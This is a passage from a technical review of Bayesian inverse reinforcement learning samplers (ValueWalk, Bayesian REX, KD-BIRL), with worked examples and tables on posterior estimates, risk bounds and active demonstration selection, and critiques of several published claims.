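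*Walking the Values* proves that a chain satisfying detailed balance for the Q-values also satisfies it for the rewards. Changing variables gives the density and the transition probabilities the same determinant as a factor, so it cancels from their ratio. The proof requires the target density to include the determinant and the Bellman equation to use an exact maximum. The code replaces the maximum with a softmax-weighted average, which is smooth. With two actions, the average falls short of the maximum by at most 0.28 divided by a sharpness parameter that the programmer sets separately from β. The determinant formula also becomes approximate, because it ignores how the weights in the average change with Q. Both errors are small when the sharpness parameter is large.

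### How the gradient helps

When the reward is a simple function of the Q-values, the gradient of the log posterior is too, and it gives the direction in which to change all the Q-values at once to make the proposal more plausible. At the current point in the two-room example, the gradient is +0.29 for moving from X, −0.29 for staying in X, −0.1 for staying in Y and 0 for moving from Y. The first two numbers come from the demonstration, and the third comes from the prior, which favours rewards near zero.

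Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses this gradient to simulate a ball rolling over a landscape whose low ground is where the posterior is high. With g(Q) for the gradient and ε for a small time step, one proposal works as follows:

1. Draw a random momentum m, with one standard normal number for each Q-value.
2. Add (ε/2) g(Q) to m.
3. Add εm to Q.
4. Add (ε/2) g(Q) to m, using the new Q.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to trace out a path.
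6. Compute the total energy at each end of the path and accept the end point with probability min{1, exp(H_start − H_end)}, where

$$H = -\log p(Q \mid D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$$

A ball rolling without friction keeps its total energy, so the acceptance test would accept every proposal if the simulation were exact. The simulation makes small errors because its time steps are finite, and the test corrects for them. Because momentum carries the ball in one direction for many steps, HMC avoids much of the backtracking that makes a random walk slow. ValueWalk uses a variant of HMC, the No-U-Turn Sampler, which ends the path when it starts to double back, so the programmer doesn't have to choose the path's length.

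HMC can also sample rewards directly, but each step along the path then produces a new reward function, which may have a different optimal policy. A path of 30 steps could require planning 30 times for one proposal. Sampling Q-values combines well with HMC because each step then takes little computation.

### Where the speed comes from

To separate the two gains, Bajgar and colleagues also built PolicyWalk-HMC, which samples rewards with HMC but still plans. They timed all three samplers on gridworlds of increasing size. The first three columns of numbers show seconds per effective sample.

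| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk-HMC | ValueWalk | Gain from HMC | Further gain from sampling values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.1× | 4.0× |
| 36 | 9.00 | 4.18 | 0.71 | 2.2× | 5.9× |
| 144 | 246.43 | 18.44 | 0.77 | 13× | 24× |

With 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days, PolicyWalk-HMC about five hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. The gains from HMC and from sampling values both grow with the size of the problem. On the smallest grid, HMC hardly helps, and nearly all the improvement comes from sampling values.

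This split depends on the order of the comparison. Nobody ran a plain random walk over values, so the table doesn't show how much of its advantage ValueWalk would keep without HMC. The posterior also has a different shape over values than over rewards, which alone could make it easier or harder to explore. The figures may also make PolicyWalk look somewhat worse than it is, if the code planned at every step instead of using the 2007 algorithm's check.

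ValueWalk's running time barely rises between 36 and 144 states, which suggests that much of it is fixed overhead. It must eventually rise more steeply, because the matrices grow with the number of states.

ValueWalk's samples look sound. On the nine-state grid, their R-hat was at most 1.01 for every reward. In a later test by Bajgar and colleagues on 100 random 64-state gridworlds, ValueWalk's 90% credible intervals contained the true reward 88.8% of the time, slightly below the 90% that an exact sampler with the right prior would average.

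The nine-state posterior also shows why a sampler that assumes no particular shape is useful. The demonstrator heads for the goal, which suggests a positive reward there. But reaching the goal ends the episode, so a mildly negative reward fits too, provided the other squares have negative rewards that the demonstrator wants to escape. A separate bell curve for each square's reward could not represent this dependence between rewards.

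### Continuous states

A robot's position or a lander's speed varies continuously, so a table can't hold a Q-value for every state. The continuous version of ValueWalk therefore samples the weights of a small neural network that computes Q-values from a state's features. The likelihood has the same form, but computing the reward now requires approximations.

The inverse Bellman equation needs the average value of the next state. With a simulator, the program can draw several next states and average their values. With only recorded demonstrations, it uses the one next state in the record. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its Q-value is 4.5. The formula gives a reward of 4.5 − 9 = −4.5 if the record contains the good outcome and +4.5 if it contains the bad one. The true reward is 0, so the error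 comes entirely from which outcome happened to be recorded. This should do little harm in the three control tasks that Bajgar and colleagues used (balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft), where outcomes are nearly deterministic.

The program also computes rewards only at a finite set of points, usually the recorded states and actions, and applies the prior there. Without information about the consequences of an avoided action, the method can't infer that they are bad. In the small gridworld, for example, the unsafe square's estimated reward would be no lower than under the prior if no demonstration entered the square and the method had no model of the environment.

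This version also has no determinant, because the network's weights and the chosen rewards generally differ in number. The sampler in effect adds an unstated prior that is flat over the weights. Bajgar and colleagues say their method samples from the true posterior given enough computation, but this is accurate only for the finite version, when the transition probabilities are either known or sampled by the chain along with the Q-values.

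ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to run, even though its networks were tiny, from a single layer of 8 units for the pole to two layers of 24 for the lander. AVRIL, a variational method that fits an approximate posterior by optimisation, took one to five minutes on the same tasks. ValueWalk's long run is needed only once, and choosing an action afterwards takes less than a millisecond. But its running times on such small networks explain why Bajgar and colleagues later kept the Q-values and replaced the sampling with a variational approximation, QVIRL.

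### Rankings instead of planning

Brown and colleagues' Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) also avoids planning, but it uses a different kind of evidence, namely judgements about which of several demonstrations are better. It does not compare each action with the alternatives, so it never needs a Q-value.

Write R(τ) for the sum of the rewards of the states in trajectory τ. The probability that a judge prefers trajectory j to trajectory i follows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

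$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

The same softmax rule now describes a judge choosing between two finished trajectories, so β measures how reliable the judgement is. The denominator has only two terms, so the sampler can compute it exactly.

Atari screens are too large for a table of rewards, so Bayesian REX first trains a neural network to summarise each screen in 64 numbers. The training tasks include predicting which action came between two screens, predicting the next screen, estimating how far apart two screens are in time and reconstructing the screen itself. The network also learns from the rankings. The method then freezes it and treats the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 features. The return of a trajectory is therefore the same weighted sum of its feature totals, which the program adds up once and stores:

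$$R(\tau) = w^{\top} \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s)$$

The sampler only has to multiply each proposed w by the stored totals, one set for each demonstration. With 12 demonstrations and all 66 pairs ranked, it produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

Successive samples are very similar. Each proposal adds normal noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in most games, then rescales the vector to length one. Even if the sampler accepted every move, a walk with no data would take roughly 1,300 steps to reach a position mostly unrelated to its starting point, so 100,000 samples would be equivalent to about 40 independent ones. Informative rankings leave a smaller region to explore but also cause rejections, so the actual figure could be higher or lower. Sampling is still much faster than it would be with planning at every step, but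 the number of samples is a poor measure of how well the chain has covered the posterior. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their safety bounds depend on rapid mixing, as well as on good features and accurate preferences.

### What the rankings assume

Bayesian REX relies on accurate rankings rather than a nearly optimal demonstrator, since even bad demonstrations are useful if someone ranks them correctly. In the Atari experiments, the rankings came from the true game scores, so they contained no mistakes.

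The likelihood also multiplies one factor per pair, as if the judge made each comparison separately. Misreading one of 12 demonstrations could cause the judge to get up to 11 comparisons wrong. The model would count these as 11 independent errors, making the posterior too confident.

Another assumption concerns trajectory length. A constant added to every state's reward cancels out of the action-based softmax, but here it cancels only if all trajectories have the same length. If two games last 1,000 and 1,200 steps, adding 0.01 to each step's reward multiplies the odds in favour of the longer game by e², about 7.4. Better players usually survive longer, so it is hard to separate playing well from staying alive using the rankings. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing lasted almost 100,000 steps and scored zero, yet its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for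 the best of four trained policies.

Brown and colleagues say that such shifts don't affect the ranking likelihood, and use this to justify a prior that rules out any w giving the worst demonstration a negative return. The claim about shifts holds for a constant added to every trajectory's total, but not for one added to every state's reward. The prior is also misprinted. It tests whether an exponential is below zero, which never happens, so it would reject every reward.

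The sampler never changes the features, so the posterior contains no uncertainty about them. If the network fails to encode something the demonstrator cares about, every sampled reward will omit it, and the samples may still agree closely.

Brown and colleagues compared ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with Bayesian REX on 100 random 36-state gridworlds, which are small enough for planning to be practical. The ordinary method received optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX received random trajectories ranked by their true returns. With two demonstrations, the policy loss was 0.044 for the ordinary method and 1.779 for Bayesian REX, which had only one comparison to learn from. With ten, the losses were 0.020 and 0.019, and with thirty, both were 0.006. When both methods received only optimal demonstrations, Bayesian REX ranked them above random trajectories and did much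 worse than the ordinary method once there were more than five. Rankings are therefore a good substitute for planning if someone can supply them, but Bayesian REX makes poor use of demonstrations that are uniformly good.

### Learning the likelihood from known rewards

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers an observer who has records of other demonstrators whose rewards are known. Its main example is a hospital, where clinical notes state the goals of past treatments and the observer wants to infer a new doctor's goals from a few patients. The method estimates how probable each action is under a candidate reward from what demonstrators with similar rewards did.

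It uses kernel density estimation, which weights past observations by their closeness to the case in question. Given m past records, each with a state, an action and a reward function $R_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\, K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} K'(R,R_j)}$$

K and K′ are bell-shaped functions that are largest when their two arguments match. Suppose a single number measures how much a walker prefers coffee to books. Past walkers with a preference of 1 chose the café 90% of the time, those with −1 chose it 20% of the time, and both groups have the same number of records. For a candidate preference of 0.5, a kernel with a width of 1 gives the first group 73% of the weight, so the estimated probability of choosing the café is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2, or 0.71.

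Sampling requires no planning, although someone without suitable records could create them by solving the MDP for many rewards in advance. Mandyam and colleagues sample the posterior with HMC. They prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that explain the behaviour as well as the true reward does, if both the past and the new records grow without limit and the past rewards cover the whole space of possible rewards. They describe this as the first such guarantee for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

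Their experiments are far from meeting that condition, with only two to four past reward functions. With their bell-shaped kernel, J past rewards can provide information about at most J − 1 combinations of a candidate's entries. In their four-square gridworld, one past reward was 1 in the first square and the other was 1 in the second. The estimated likelihood then depends only on the difference between a candidate's first two rewards, so the demonstrations provide no information about the other two squares. The paper nevertheless reports a posterior concentrated near the true reward in every square. Its formula can't produce that posterior from those two tasks and a uniform prior, so the experiment probably used something the paper doesn't describe.

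The same count helps explain why the method got some squares wrong on a 25-square grid with three past rewards. Mandyam and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of estimating densities in high dimensions, and respond by describing rewards with a few features. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 measurements and the treatment into three features and used four past rewards, just enough to inform all three weights. With fewer than 1,000 new observations, the inferred rewards led to policies at least as good as AVRIL's.

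Besides being faster, the method doesn't assume that demonstrators follow the softmax rule, because it learns from examples how rewards lead to behaviour. If past and new demonstrators make the same systematic mistakes, the estimated likelihood will include them. Mandyam and colleagues expect imperfect past demonstrations to make the estimates less accurate, but this should depend mainly on whether both groups share the same imperfections.

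In exchange, this approach makes a stronger independence assumption than the softmax likelihood. It estimates the probability of the state as well as the action, so the states a demonstrator visits count as evidence about the demonstrator's reward. A doctor whose patients arrive sicker than usual could therefore appear to have different goals. Multiplying the estimates over a record also treats successive states as independent draws, although each state depends heavily on the one before. The softmax likelihood avoids both problems by taking the visited states as given and modelling only the choice of action.

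### Watching a learner's gradients

The demonstrator may still be learning. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, studies an observer who watches learners adjust their parameters θ to increase their expected reward R(θ). Each adjustment is a small step along a noisy estimate of the gradient of R, so the observer can estimate that gradient from the difference between successive values of θ. The motivating example is a radar that adapts its settings while an adversary watches.

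The observer runs a Langevin sampler, which moves uphill along a gradient and adds random noise at each step. It is closely related to HMC with a path of one step, but without the acceptance test. Ordinarily, the sampler would ask for the gradient at its own position x. Here it has to use gradients at whatever points the learners visit. One of Krishnamurthy's versions is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{\mu\kappa}{2}\, \frac{K_\Delta(\theta_k - x_k)}{\pi(x_k)}\, \nabla r_k(\theta_k) + \sqrt{\mu}\, n_k$$

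Here μ is the step size, $\nabla r_k(\theta_k)$ is the learner's noisy gradient and $n_k$ is standard normal noise. The kernel $K_\Delta$ makes a gradient count only if the learner was close to x. Learners start at random points with density π, so the sampler receives more gradients from some regions than from others, and dividing by π corrects for this. For small steps and a narrow kernel, the samples approach a density proportional to exp(κR(x)), where κ is the ratio of the learner's step size to the sampler's.

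These samples are points in the learner's parameter space, so their density is not a posterior over reward functions. They cluster where the expected reward is high, and the logarithm of their density recovers R up to an unknown scale and an added constant. The sampler needs no planning or model of the environment, and its constant step size lets it track a reward that changes over time. But in many dimensions, learners seldom pass close to x, so most of their gradients get almost no weight. Krishnamurthy proposes a version with several kernels for high-dimensional problems. The approach also requires access to the learner's parameters, which an observer might get from a training log but not from watching a person.

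## From posterior samples to a reward estimate and a policy

A sampler returns thousands of reward functions, but a robot can follow only one policy, and a biologist usually wants one estimate of what an animal values. Ramachandran and Amir choose a loss, which measures how bad a wrong answer is, and pick the reward function or policy with the lowest average loss over the posterior.

### Mean, median or peak

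The posterior mean, which averages the samples state by state, minimises the expected squared error. The median of each state's reward minimises the expected sum of absolute errors. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the reward with the highest posterior density. It is the best choice only if a small error is as bad as a large one.

Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the squared loss omits the square, which leaves the Euclidean distance. The posterior mean doesn't generally minimise the expected distance. With a single unknown reward, for instance, the distance is the absolute error, so the posterior median minimises its expected value.

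These estimates can differ a lot when the posterior has several peaks. Suppose that in the four-state example, where the demonstrator might be returning to s1, s2 or s3, the posterior consists of three equally likely rewards, each of which gives 1 to a different one of these states and 0 to the others.

| Estimate | Rewards of s1, s2, s3 | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
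| Mean | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Median | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One of the peaks | 1, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The mean matches none of the three explanations. The median is the degenerate zero reward, because each state taken alone is probably worth nothing. Each peak is a coherent explanation but has a two-in-three chance of being the wrong one. A tall peak can also be so narrow that it holds little of the probability. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean for posteriors of this kind because they consider it more representative. Reporting all three peaks would be better still for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator values.

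### Choi and Kim's case for the peak

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over infinitely many rewards that contradict the demonstrations, so the mean may contradict them too. Their example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the first action is optimal in every state. The learner sees optimal actions for every state and must infer the two end rewards, knowing both lie between 0 and 1.

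The MAP reward leads to the demonstrator's policy, but under the mean reward's policy an agent that starts at the left end stays there and, with a uniform prior, also returns there from the next state. Assuming that an agent trying to step off the chain stays in place, trying to move right from the left end is optimal only when the left reward is less than about 26% of the right one. Only 13% of possible reward pairs meet this condition, so the mean reward does not meet it when the evidence is weak.

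The normal priors in this example favour the MAP estimate more than they appear to. They are centred on the true reward values, 0.1 and 1, and cut off outside the range from 0 to 1. Choi and Kim say they set the prior mean to the true reward, but the cutoff moves the means to 0.47 and 0.54. The peaks stay at 0.1 and 1, so the MAP estimate would have been exactly right before any demonstration. This doesn't explain the result under the uniform prior, where the MAP estimate is the reward that makes the observed actions most probable.

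The posterior mean reward fails to reproduce the demonstrated policy here partly because the softmax model allows for any observed action to be a mistake. If the learner were certain that the demonstrator was optimal, the mean would reproduce that policy. This is because the rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which contains any average of its points.

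Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on gridworlds of 24 by 24 squares (with 36 or 144 reward weights) and 32 by 32 squares (with 64 or 256). Both methods used the same likelihood and priors.

| Prior | Weights | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value lost, mean | Value lost, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
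| Uniform | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Their claim that MAP is "consistently better" on both measures holds under the Gaussian prior but not under the uniform prior, where the mean was closer to the true weights in all four settings and lost less value in one.

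The Gaussian rows are puzzling because the weights were drawn from that prior. With the right prior and the right model of the demonstrator, no estimate can have a lower average squared error than the posterior mean, so something else must have raised its error. The model assumed a softmax demonstrator, but the actual one was optimal, and each figure averages only ten sets of demonstrations. The sampler may also have stopped before it converged. It took far longer than the gradient search that Choi and Kim used to find the peak, and they give no results for it on problems with 576 and 1,024 weights. The differences in the table probably reflect the two algorithms as much as the two estimates.

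The last test is a car race with 3,150 states and a driver who likes speed. The true weights were 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for driving fast. MAP gave 1.00 and 0.29, and the mean gave 0.96 and 0.32. These estimates are similar, and both overstate the speed weight by a factor of about three, but the resulting policies differed more. The driver reached the goal in 20 steps on average, while the policy from MAP took 25 and the policy from the mean took 33, because an agent that overvalues speed has a reason to keep driving. Here too, the prior for the goal weight peaked at its true value.

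The advantage of MAP is that it takes less computation, because finding a peak is an optimisation problem and needs no converged chain. If the posterior has several peaks, though, the search may stop at a minor one.

### The best policy for an uncertain reward

For apprenticeship learning, the error in the reward matters less than the policy loss, which is the value an apprentice loses by following π instead of the optimal policy for the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir show that planning with the posterior mean reward minimises the expected policy loss, at least when the loss is a sum over states.

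The proof uses the fact that the values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards. The expected value of π over the posterior therefore equals its value under the mean reward $\bar R$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s \big(V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)\big)\Big] = \sum_s \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s)\big] - \sum_s V^{\pi}_{\bar R}(s)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, so minimizing the expected loss means maximizing the second sum. The optimal policy for $\bar R$ does this because it has the highest value under $\bar R$ in every state. The argument also works with any nonnegative weights on the states, such as the probability of starting in each.

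A reward that describes the demonstrator badly can still be the right one to plan with. In Choi and Kim's chain, the policy that is optimal for the exact posterior mean has the lowest expected loss over the rewards the learner still considers possible. It does badly under the true reward because the learner has not yet ruled out enough other rewards.

The 2007 theorem is stated more broadly, with the same policy minimising the expected loss under every norm, which would include the largest loss in any state. The proof shows that the policy maximises the expected value in each state separately, then concludes that it also minimises the expected norm. But for any norm other than the sum, the expected norm depends on which losses occur together, and state-by-state averages don't contain that information.

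An example with two decision states and two equally likely rewards, A and B, shows the gap. In state 1, option a loses 1 under A and option b loses 1.1 under B. In state 2, option a loses 1 under B and option b loses 1.1 under A. All other losses are zero.

| Choice in state 1, state 2 | Losses under A | Losses under B | Expected sum | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
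| a, b | 1 and 1.1 | 0 and 0 | 1.05 | 0.55 |

Option a has the lower expected loss in each state, 0.50 against 0.55, so the policy for the mean reward chooses a in both states. This minimizes the expected sum of the losses, but it always incurs a loss of 1 in one of the two states. If the policy instead chooses a and then b, both losses occur under the same reward, so there is an even chance of no loss. The expected Euclidean norm of the losses is also lower for a and then b, at 0.74 against 1.

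Ramachandran and Amir used the sum to measure policy loss in their experiments, so the error doesn't affect those results. It matters to anyone who cites the theorem for a guarantee about the worst state.

### Avoiding what might be bad

A learner that only has to minimize average loss, and will see no more data, needs only the mean of the samples. Their spread is useful when some mistakes are too harmful to risk.

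Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a small gridworld in which the learner knows every reward except that of the middle square on the right-hand edge. The learner's prior for that reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The goal is in the top right corner, and the learner sees one demonstration, which is consistent with the unknown square being either good or bad. The apprentice starts in the bottom right corner, from which it can go up through the unknown square or take a longer route to the left.

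When the apprentice plans with the mean reward, going up has a Q-value of 8.0 and going left has 5.2, so it cuts through. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the Q-value of going up falls to 2.7 and it goes round. The apprentice switches routes when the penalty is about one standard deviation, so its choice depends on how cautious the designer wants it to be.

Subtracting a penalty from each square works well with one unknown, but with many it treats every uncertain square on a route as bad at the same time, which may be very unlikely. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) works with whole reward functions instead. It uses a balance, set by the user, between a policy's expected return and its conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst few per cent of the posterior. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation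 Learning* (2021) extends this to continuous states and actions. On random gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues found that such policies improve the bad cases but somewhat reduce the average return.

### Putting a bound on the loss

Samples can also help decide whether a policy is good enough to use. Brown and Niekum take any policy, compute its loss under each sampled reward and sort the results. The α-value at risk is the loss that the policy stays at or below with posterior probability α. Since a finite sample gives only an estimate of it, they move up the sorted list to allow for chance. With N samples, they report the loss in position

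$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Their gridworld runs of 10,000 steps leave 495 samples after burn-in and thinning. For α = 0.95, the bound is the 478th smallest loss, whereas the plain estimate would be the 471st.

This margin accounts only for the error from having few samples, and it assumes the samples are independent. It doesn't account for a chain that has missed a peak, or a wrong prior or β. In tests where the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, the bounds were reliable for β above 1 and up to 10, but often fell below the true loss when β was 50.

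When the model was right, the bounds were tight. On 200 random nine-by-nine gridworlds, the 95% bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it held in 98% of trials. An older bound by Syed and Schapire exceeded the true loss by 143 and 48, respectively. The loss in these worlds can't exceed 20, so the older bound was uninformative. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would need 23,146 demonstrations to match theirs with one, although the formula in their appendix gives about half that number. Part of the advantage comes from stronger assumptions. Their bound assumes a softmax demonstrator and a prior, which the older bound doesn't need, and in these tests the prior matched how the rewards were drawn.

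Brown and Niekum ranked three policies in a driving simulation after one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes. The first policy avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, the second ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. The bounds from the posterior were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which is the correct order. A worst-case bound based only on how often each policy visits each feature ranked the safe policy last, because that policy used the lanes differently from the demonstrator. The posterior was based on the demonstrator's individual actions, which indicated that collisions matter more than lanes.

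### Choosing the next demonstration

If the bound is too high, the learner can ask for more demonstrations and use the samples to choose which states to ask about. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces ActiveVaR, which computes the value at risk separately for each starting state. It asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest value at risk, and stops once every state is below a chosen threshold. In a gridworld with a barrier, where the agent could start in any state, asking about random states took on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to reach a low worst-case loss.

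ActiveVaR asks about the state with the highest value at risk, which isn't always the state where an answer would reduce expected loss the most. Suppose an apprentice faces two choices in a row. The options have rewards of 2 and −2 in the first choice and 10 and −10 in the second, but the apprentice doesn't know which option has which reward. With γ = 0.9, the 90% value at risk is 22 starting from the first choice and 20 starting from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If the apprentice is equally likely to start at either choice, its expected loss is 10.5. A clear answer about the first choice lowers this to 9.5, while a clear answer about the second lowers it to 1. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this example but still calls ActiveVaR a strong option in practice.

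Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the starting state ξ from which a whole demonstrated trajectory τ should reveal most about the reward:

$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid R,\, \xi}\big[\log p(\tau \mid R, \xi) - \log p(\tau \mid \xi)\big]$$

To estimate this expected information gain, the program simulates trajectories from a softmax demonstrator under each sampled reward. It then compares each trajectory's probability under the reward that generated it with its average probability under all the samples. For the walker at the fork, with "coffee" and "books" equally likely and β = 2, watching one choice gives an expected 0.47 bits, about half of the 1 bit needed to tell which reward the walker has.

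Under an earlier rule, by Kweon, Hwang and Park, the learner requests a trajectory from where the demonstrator's predicted actions are most random. In a gridworld with a jail square that the agent can never leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so a softmax demonstrator picks among them uniformly at random. The learner then requests demonstrations from the jail for ever, even though their information gain is zero because every candidate reward predicts the same behaviour there.

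Bajgar and colleagues also found that a whole trajectory is more useful than a single action but less useful than asking about the same number of separately chosen states. The better choice depends on how much effort each requires from the demonstrator.

An apprentice needs to learn only enough about the reward to act well. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* aims for a policy that is probably approximately correct, meaning that its loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Choosing demonstrations for their information about the total loss wouldn't always achieve this. Suppose an apprentice chooses a safe option with reward 0 because it doesn't know which of two other options has reward 50 and which has −100. Its loss is certain to be 50, so a demonstration can't add information about that loss, even though it could show the apprentice the better option.

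PAC-EIG compares the apprentice's action in each state with each alternative. It labels the apprentice's action correct if the alternative is no better, approximately correct if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε, and incorrect otherwise. It then selects the demonstration request expected to give the most information about these labels. If no state has an alternative that is better by (1 − γ)ε or more, the discounted total of these gaps is below ε.

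The guarantee rests on three observations:

1. If no policy meets the criterion yet, then in some state the apprentice's action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being incorrect, where |S| is the number of states.
2. The apprentice picks the action most likely to be optimal, so it also has a fair chance of being right there. A softmax demonstrator would act differently in the two cases, so watching it yields at least a certain minimum of information.
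3. The labels contain a finite amount of uncertainty at the start, and each question removes at least that minimum on average.

Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of questions, with |A| for the number of actions:

$$\frac{4 \ln 3\; |A|^3 (|A|-1)^4\, |S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

For 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion questions. In experiments on random gridworlds of that size with two possible starting states, a variant of the method met the criterion within 50 questions. The paper doesn't claim that the bound is tight. In practice, the bound guarantees that the method can't get stuck as in the jail example, provided that the posterior samples are accurate and β is known.

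The PAC-EIG variant that did so well gives more weight to states the apprentice expects to visit, but the proof covers the unweighted method. Without the weights, PAC-EIG did about as well in those gridworlds as ActiveVaR or asking for information about the reward itself. The weighted variant's advantage there came from ignoring states the apprentice would rarely reach. On gridworlds where every state was equally likely to be the start, ActiveVaR roughly matched the information-based methods.

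## How the samplers compare with other methods

Sampling a posterior takes far more computation than finding one reward function that fits or copying the demonstrator without inferring a reward. Since 2007, researchers have tested the samplers against both alternatives, nearly always with simulated demonstrators. More recent tests also include variational methods such as AVRIL.

### Linear programming and the 2007 test

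The linear program in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes a complete policy and assumes that it is optimal, which requires the rewards to satisfy a set of linear inequalities. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy's action in each state must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to. To choose among the many rewards that satisfy these inequalities, the program maximises

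$$\sum_s \Big[ Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a \neq \pi(s)} Q^{\pi}(s,a) \Big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

with every reward between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$. The bracket is the margin by which the policy's action beats the next best one. The penalty λ favours small rewards and pushes many of them to exactly zero.

For the policy that goes right everywhere in the three-square gridworld, the margins add up to 3.42 R(C) − 1.8 R(A) − 1.62 R(B). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, any λ between 1.8 and 3.42 gives the true reward, which is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere. With λ below 1.62, the program puts −1 in A and B, and with λ above 3.42 it puts zero everywhere. The observed policy is the same in every case, so the user can't use it to choose λ.

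Ramachandran and Amir state, without proof, that this linear program returns the peak of their posterior under a Laplace prior if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. The claim is false for the likelihood they print. That likelihood increases with every reward, so when the prior's penalty is weak, the posterior in the gridworld peaks at a reward of 1 in all three squares, whereas the linear program gives −1, −1 and 1. The claim is approximately true for the softmax likelihood with its denominators included if each state has two actions and β is near zero, because the log likelihood is then roughly proportional to the sum of the margins.

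Ramachandran and Amir compared PolicyWalk with the linear program on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, with normally distributed rewards. They simulated two demonstrators. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and stopped slightly short of the optimum. The other planned a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the task needed. Neither follows the softmax rule, so the sampler's model of the demonstrator was wrong, as it was in few later tests. Its uniform prior was also wrong. PolicyWalk's rewards were still closer to the true ones than the linear program's, and its policies lost less value. Ramachandran and Amir call both improvements substantial, but they give the results only as curves and don't say how many MDPs each point averages over.

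The distance between estimated and true rewards is a weak measure. The linear program tends to put each reward at a limit or at zero, while a posterior mean stays near the middle of the range when the data are uninformative. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of zero everywhere is about √N away from them in N states. A guess of +1 or −1 in each state, unrelated to the true rewards, is about √(2N) away, or 41% further. PolicyWalk could therefore get closer to the true rewards without having learned much.

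The policy losses are better evidence, but Ramachandran and Amir don't explain how they turned recorded trajectories into the complete policy that the linear program needs. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes another version of Ng and Russell's method, which uses sampled trajectories and treats the reward as a weighted sum of features.

### A game against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, look for a good policy without settling on a reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w that are nonnegative and sum to one. The apprentice chooses a policy ψ, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst next to the demonstrator. If μ(ψ) lists the total discounted amount of each feature that the apprentice collects, and $\mu_E$ does the same for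 the demonstrator, the value of this game is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w}\; w \cdot \big(\mu(\psi) - \mu_E\big)$$

Their algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), approximates the best policy as follows:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
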